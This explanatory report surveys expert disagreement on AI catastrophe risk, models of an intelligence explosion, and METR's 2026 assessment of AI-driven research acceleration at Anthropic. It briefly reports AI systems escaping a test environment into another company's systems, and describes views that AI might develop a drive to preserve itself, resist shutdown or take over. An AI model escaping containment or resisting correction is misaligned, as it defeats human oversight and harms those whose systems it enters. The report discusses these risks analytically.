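Before the interviews, Field (2025) had surveyed 111 people with experience in AI for the paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

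Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them. For this survey, AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
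| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers' answers differed from both. This doesn't contradict the interviews, because "industry" here covers AI engineers and researchers of all kinds, few of whom are likely to work at a frontier company. But it suggests that working outside a university is not enough to make someone expect AGI soon.

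Field found that the answers formed two clusters. One group saw future AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, and thought others exaggerate its dangers. The other group saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and might resist control. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

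Field suggests that many sceptics may not know the safety literature. One of its central ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had only heard of it or had never heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think we can always turn AI off.

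However, the correlation was only −0.30, so familiarity accounted for about 9% of the variation in answers. The direction of cause is also unclear, because learning the argument might make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to look it up.

Field's experiment gives a little evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including an extract from *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a news story that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. The test was weak, because people read for only a few minutes and only 87 got past this stage, about 22 for each text. Some of the objections were also informed. One respondent compared the reasoning in the text to Kurzweil's, in which computers reach human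 intelligence once a chip has enough transistors.

### What safety leaders predict

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work, surveyed the people who were due to attend and published the answers of the 59 respondents who gave permission. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2030. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people.

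LEAP's experts answered a few months later, and their conditional median was 2050. Differences in definition don't easily explain the 17-year gap. The safety leaders had to include physical jobs, which LEAP left out, and several said this made their dates later. But LEAP required a system on sale and the agreement of a panel, which would delay its date somewhat.

The safety leaders' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. These figures are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts respondents' median of 5%, which covered only AI. The question put to the safety leaders did not mention AI, so their answers cover every cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The safety leaders also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment,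 and one put extinction itself below 10%.

The organisers invited people who already work on existential risk, and a researcher who had studied the subject and found the danger small would have had little reason to take part. The results show what committed specialists believe, so they can't establish whether studying the arguments tends to make people worried.

These specialists also feared different things. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents wanted slightly less effort to prevent a takeover by AI itself, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more.

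### What the signers of 2026 agreed to

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that soon had 1,171 signatures. The signers include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

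The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signing does not commit anyone to a date, a probability or a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they wanted the option to pause later, not a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

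People signed the statement for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, society should introduce it deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity, so someone who shares their view of AI as a normal technology could also sign. The statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, told Nolan he guessed that many signers felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

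A list of signatures can't show what share of a profession agrees, because nobody knows how many people could have signed. 1,171 signatures would be 39% of 3,000 eligible people, but 12% of 10,000. There is also no record of who read the statement and refused, who never saw it, or who agreed but preferred not to sign. Survey researchers at least know how many people they asked and can compare those who replied with those who did not.

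The signers also come disproportionately from Anthropic. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the entries, OpenAI employees 29% and Google employees 17%, although Google is by far the largest of the three employers. The list is therefore better evidence of opinion at Anthropic than at frontier companies in general.

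The statement is some evidence against the theory that company staff exaggerate for money, since people who only wanted to attract investors would have little reason to ask for tools that could slow their own work. The 267 anonymous signers also gained no publicity. But the companies lose nothing from the request for now, and a warning that a product may become uncontrollably powerful also advertises its power. The signers were not necessarily defying their employers, either. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

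In September 2026, 22 researchers made a longer case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which defines such an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark are among the authors, but 13 of the 22 gave a university affiliation, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. The paper shows that some eminent academics take the prospect as seriously as company staff do. It can't show how common that view is at universities, because the group also includes people such as Tom Davidson of Forethought, who had already published work on how an explosion might happen.

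Co-authors answer for a whole argument, so they commit themselves to more than people who sign a short statement. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They call the evidence for an explosion preliminary and "mixed", and think productivity gains so far are too small to start one. They name four things that could prevent it: ideas that become harder to find, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. They give no probability for an explosion. Olson's (2026) Axios report makes clear that they consider one far from certain, but its headline, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, suggests more certainty.

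Chan and colleagues' main calculation begins with AI doing all AI research. Better software then provides more or better automated researchers, who improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The balance between these effects is expressed as a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated that r was between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research.

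At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In two of the three branches, however, the margin of error includes values below 1, which would mean no explosion. The calculation also ignores possible shortages of computing power and data.

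Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures would allow a better estimate of r, but most of them are now known only inside the companies.

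## Would automating AI research cause an intelligence explosion?

Researchers can test I. J. Good's argument by estimating r, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Most published central estimates lie between about 0.8 and 1.9, and nearly all have margins of error that extend above and below 1. Even a high r might not lead to an intelligence explosion if automated researchers ran short of computing power for experiments, or if their skill at AI research did not carry over to other fields.

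### The argument and its model

I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. People who defend the idea today usually start with a more modest assumption: an AI that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. Many copies of it could run on chips the company already owns, and any better algorithms they found would let the same chips run more copies or smarter ones. Human research doesn't feed back on itself so directly, because a discovery in chemistry doesn't create more chemists. Chip factories take years to build, so defenders ask whether there could be a "software intelligence explosion", driven by better software alone on a fixed amount of hardware.

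AI already helps improve AI to some extent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. But improvements may also become harder to find, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

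The simplest model of the process needs only two quantities. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the total research effort spent on it so far, and assume that

A = R^r

Here r is the number of times software quality doubles when total effort doubles. If r is 2, twice the effort makes the software four times as good. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as good does twice as much research each month. Total effort therefore grows at a rate proportional to A, where k is a constant:

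dR/dt = kA

In percentage terms, A grows r times as fast as R, so its growth rate is rkA/R. Replacing R with A^(1/r) gives

growth rate of A = r × k × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

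Comparing the effort needed with the workforce available gives the same result. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the automated workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 2, the next doubling needs 41% more effort, and a workforce twice as productive finishes it in 71% of the time the previous one took. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

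| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14.5 years | 53 years |

Improvements become harder to find in all three cases, including the explosion. Rising research costs are compatible with an explosion if the automated workforce grows faster than the costs do. El Louadi expected each improvement to need less effort once AI began to automate research, and took the rising costs as evidence against an explosion.

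At r = 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in the first 41 months, which is impossible, so it must stop applying at some point. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore make r fall towards zero as software approaches a ceiling. They put the ceiling between one million and ten million billion (10^16) times the efficiency of the first AI that can automate AI research. They based this range partly on a comparison of AI training with how efficiently people learn, and partly on guesses about how far software could surpass human learning.

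They also account for a thousand researchers working at once achieving less than a thousand times as much as one, because researchers duplicate work and wait for each other's results. In their version, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p is 1 in the simple model and 0.3 under their median assumptions. A lower p makes the acceleration much gentler but doesn't change whether progress accelerates. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last if p is 1, and 97% if p is 0.3.

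### How large is r?

A central objection in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is that research usually becomes less productive as the easy discoveries run out. The history of other industries supports him. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. But the model already includes these diminishing returns, so the objection succeeds only if they are steep enough to keep r below 1 in AI research.

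Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both triple every year, r is 1, and Cunningham and colleagues use roughly those figures. They also list estimates of annual software progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With research effort tripling, the lowest would make r about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1. Some of these estimates cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process of building an AI model, but the choice of estimate can determine whether a model that uses r produces an explosion.

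The table shows several published estimates. Tadepalli (2026) collected most of them for comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The sources include a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which provides two of the estimates.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
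|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1, and it has a serious weakness. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing, but language models also rely on ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a design feature inspired by work on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill think that outside research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so counting it could raise r further. Other flaws in the data could raise or lower r. For example, they had only an average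 rate of software progress and had to assume that the rate was constant.

Davidson and Houlden's value of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. They began with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training can produce smarter models as well as cheaper ones. They then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because their scenario has no growth in computing power for experiments, then to 1.7 because past researchers could find easy improvements each time larger computers became available, and finally to 1.2 because they expected returns to worsen by 2030. Each adjustment has a plausible reason, but a modest change to any of the larger ones could move the result across the threshold.

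They used this range for r to simulate a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assumed this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. In about 60% of simulations, the following year brought at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace, and in about 20% it brought at least ten years' worth. They roughly estimate that the median forecast in *AI 2027* is about as fast as the fastest fifth of their simulations.

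These results depend on the initial speed-up as well as on r. If progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, the first year would bring roughly three years' worth of software improvement even if r is 0.7, with the other assumptions kept at their medians. An r below 1 therefore rules out continuing acceleration, but not a short period of very fast progress.

Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate addresses another problem with the simple model, which assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

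In Tadepalli's alternative, AI has to improve in two ways. Its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, has to grow, or the tasks that still need people will hold up the rest. Its efficiency, the amount of work it does with a given number of chips, also has to grow, or the same automated workforce will be spread over more and more tasks. Each has its own version of r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

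For efficiency, Tadepalli divided the logarithm of growth in AI software efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the logarithm of growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold) and got a return of 1.07. For capability, the main evidence was METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumed that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gave a return of 3.45, although the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1.

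When Tadepalli drew a random value for each input from its range, both conditions held in 49% of cases. That figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of cases. An explosion occurred in 85% of the cases in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

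Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether AI research was already accelerating by itself in September 2026. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for AI research to accelerate by itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

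The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude models gained 16 points after Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, and the company's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold increase would average only about 9% per point. That is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over the period as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the end of the period, because the 9% is an average and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing.

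### Would automated researchers run short of computing power?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on computer chips. A company with a million automated researchers and no new chips might have a million proposals waiting for the same machines. Many sceptics consider this limit the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion.

Economists represent the problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs produces. Let L be the amount of thinking devoted to research, K the computing power available for experiments and F the resulting pace of progress, with all three equal to 1 today. If the two inputs start out equally important, a common form is

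F = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are poor substitutes. As L grows without limit, L^ρ then shrinks towards zero, and on fixed hardware F approaches 2^(−1/ρ) but never exceeds it. Even an unlimited number of automated researchers would therefore produce only a limited speed-up. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and is below 1 for poor substitutes.

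| σ | ρ | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI supported the objection with a study of US manufacturing that put σ at about 0.7, which would limit the speed-up to roughly six times. But factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two inputs would seem to be good substitutes.

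On that measure, thinking and computing power were substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Models had grown so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

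Neither estimate is reliable. They come from only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments each company could run never changes, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their study does show that the answer depends on whether AI research needs large experiments or just many experiments.

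Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that AI research mostly needs many experiments rather than very large ones. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so better software increases the number of experiments as well as the supply of research labour. Sceptics can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better software doesn't increase the number of those. Davidson answered that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run had fallen over the previous decade, because the largest models had grown faster than the supply of chips. Algorithms had kept improving anyway.

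Research from the University of Chicago's XLab supports the sceptics on this point. The algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). Davidson's historical argument shows that progress can continue with fewer large experiments, but not that it could become ten times as fast with the same number.

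Davidson also doubted that figures from manufacturing apply. Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more. Their data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in how smart or fast they are. Over longer periods, industries reorganise to make better use of whatever they have in abundance, and fast-thinking AI might do this in days. A commenter on the article added that the formula limits both inputs equally. If AI companies had their present staff but only a person with an abacus for computing, the formula would imply that all of today's chips could make them only a few times faster.

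These are good reasons to distrust the low limits in the table, but they don't establish a high one. Davidson thought a limit below ten times was implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant help, but nobody has tested those opinions at close to the necessary scale. Davidson cautiously estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective computing power for training at least 100,000-fold within a year.

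Even when σ is 1 and there is no upper limit, fixed hardware reduces the value of extra researchers. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. Under their assumptions, doubling the amount of thinking without adding computing power would increase effective research by only 26%, and all their estimates of r would have to be divided by three. Their value for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.63, below the threshold for an explosion.

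Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. Dividing by three instead would have brought their r below 1 even before their final adjustment. The main disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates is therefore about how much of past research productivity would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing, and less about how productive that research has been.

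The supply of chips is unlikely to stop growing, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. More chips could speed up progress even if better software alone could not. But that route is slower and depends on factories, power stations and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

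### Would better AI research lead to superintelligence?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion on different grounds in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving a brain alone would achieve little. In his view, most of what people can do comes from tools and knowledge that civilisation has built up over centuries. He also pointed out that science already uses its discoveries to make further discoveries, yet its progress has not accelerated explosively.

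The software model avoids part of this objection because it describes an organisation rather than a single mind. Automated researchers would have the company's code, its chips and everything people have published. The comparison with science also overlooks the most important difference, since scientific discoveries don't multiply the number of scientists. But Chollet's point about the environment is still serious, because a data centre gives AI little direct experience of hospitals, law courts or factories.

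Automating AI research may speed up progress less if that progress depends on data. In an essay that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Beren Millidge argued that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data, such as cleaner text and better training exercises. Companies can probably gain from cleaning up existing text only once. AI might be able to write new exercises, but it can check the answers much more easily in programming or mathematics than in management or medicine. Testing a new treatment, for example, means waiting to see how patients respond, however fast the AI works.

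Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, probably in software, mathematics, games and other fields where computers can check results. But they think narrow progress could spread. For example, automated researchers might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples, which would greatly reduce the need for data in other fields.

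Acceleration could also be short-lived within AI research itself. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It could look like the beginning of an explosion, but it would end unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

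*State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts more broadly that AI will become more reliable at many tasks without causing "seismic shifts" in any field. It argues that AI may become far better than people at fixing a bug while software development remains subject to much the same constraints. In 2026 the AI100 panel found that AI was already transforming mathematics and software development, which counts against the prediction that no field will see seismic shifts. But work is easiest to check in those two fields, so their transformation doesn't show that the same will soon happen elsewhere.

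The last step became more important in November 2026, when the AI Futures Project used a measured speed-up at Anthropic to forecast superhuman AI researchers in 2027. It also gave substantial odds to AI matching or beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that the speed-up was evidence only about the first forecast. Many people with later timelines already expect AI to automate AI research but think a shortage of data from other fields will then slow progress, and faster AI research at one company gives them no reason to change their minds about that shortage.

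Defenders of a fast takeoff can reply that learning new subjects efficiently is a problem in AI research, so good enough automated researchers would solve it. This is possible, but it is a further prediction that no estimate of r can confirm, because measuring software quality with a single number, as the model does, assumes that an improvement in AI research is an improvement in everything that matters.

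### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Experts disagree partly because they define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for AI capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, which is physically impossible. They call progress that keeps speeding up without more staff or chips "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues require only that AI compress years of advances into months or less.

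The same future can count as an intelligence explosion under one of these definitions but not another, so people who expect the same events could still disagree about what to call them. If automated researchers sped up progress tenfold and a shortage of chips then prevented any further acceleration, a decade of advances at the old pace would take a year. Chan and colleagues could call this an intelligence explosion, but under Cunningham and colleagues' definitions it would not even be a self-sustaining acceleration.

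The word "intelligence" causes a similar problem, because most of the models count how many AI workers a company can run, while most people imagine AI becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Davidson and Houlden convert a smarter AI into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful, but they call the conversion speculative. The effect of smarter researchers on the speed of research is an empirical question, but nobody has good data on it yet.

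Evidence could also settle how fast AI is becoming more efficient, how steeply research returns diminish and whether results from small experiments hold for large models. Tadepalli calculated that knowing the rate of efficiency growth would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion. Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring how much computing power limits research by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. But only a company that trains frontier models has enough chips to check whether a discovery still works at the largest scale.

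## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and what do experts conclude from it?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons, study many of its internal figures. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. Some forecasters now expect an intelligence explosion sooner as a result. Others think METR overestimated AI's contribution. Outsiders can't fully check METR's findings because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before publication.

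### What METR saw

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, though METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

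METR, which had the right to disclose any redactions, reported that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and said this information could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

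METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

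On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

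The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters in practice, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

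METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

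### What "twice as fast" means

METR's main public estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. The rate of progress is how many points the best models gain in a year. For example, if Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, a rate 1.9 times as high would be 19 points a year.

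| Method | Progress since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for random error in the main analysis but not for the choice of analysis, which matters more at the lower end. To explain the figure of 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's old scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment accepted a factor of about two.

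At 1.9 times its earlier rate of progress, Anthropic did in one year roughly what would previously have taken two. This doesn't mean that its models are twice as intelligent or that AI does half the research. The figure also covers only "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

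A doubled rate isn't an intelligence explosion either, because METR estimated an average for one year, not a rate that keeps rising. The rate of progress could double and then stay at that level, even if r, the return on research effort in the simple growth model, is below 1. But METR worried that the acceleration could compound, and found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its staff concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told them of "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

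METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under the lower estimate of 1.4 times, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. METR is much more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause than it is in the 80% figure.

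### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through more computing power for training and better software. That computing power did not grow faster than before, so better software had to supply all the extra progress. To double the total, software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two thirds of the progress, and three times as fast if it used to provide half. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

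Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that computing power for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. The pace of software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary speed-up of researchers' work may be about tenfold. A researcher sped up tenfold does ten days' work in a day, which is more valuable than having nine assistants.

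Estimates of the actual speed-up vary enormously.

| Estimate | Basis | Researchers' speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Informal polls on Slack | 12 times |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Labour needed to double overall progress | About 10 times |
| METR, July 2026 | An eightfold rise in code output | 2.3–2.9 times |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | Trade-offs reported by OpenAI researchers | About 1.3 times |

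The poll figure is close to Cotra's, but it is poor evidence. Staff answered by adding emoji to a message, and METR itself gave the polls very little weight. Tadepalli used a sevenfold speed-up in an early explanation of METR's findings, then worked out that it would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree with either statement.

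OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question for *Research acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, enough to make overall progress only 10–12% faster. Tadepalli thinks the true effect at Anthropic was probably larger, but not by very much. The OpenAI figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already added, and people may judge hypothetical trades no better than they judge their own productivity.

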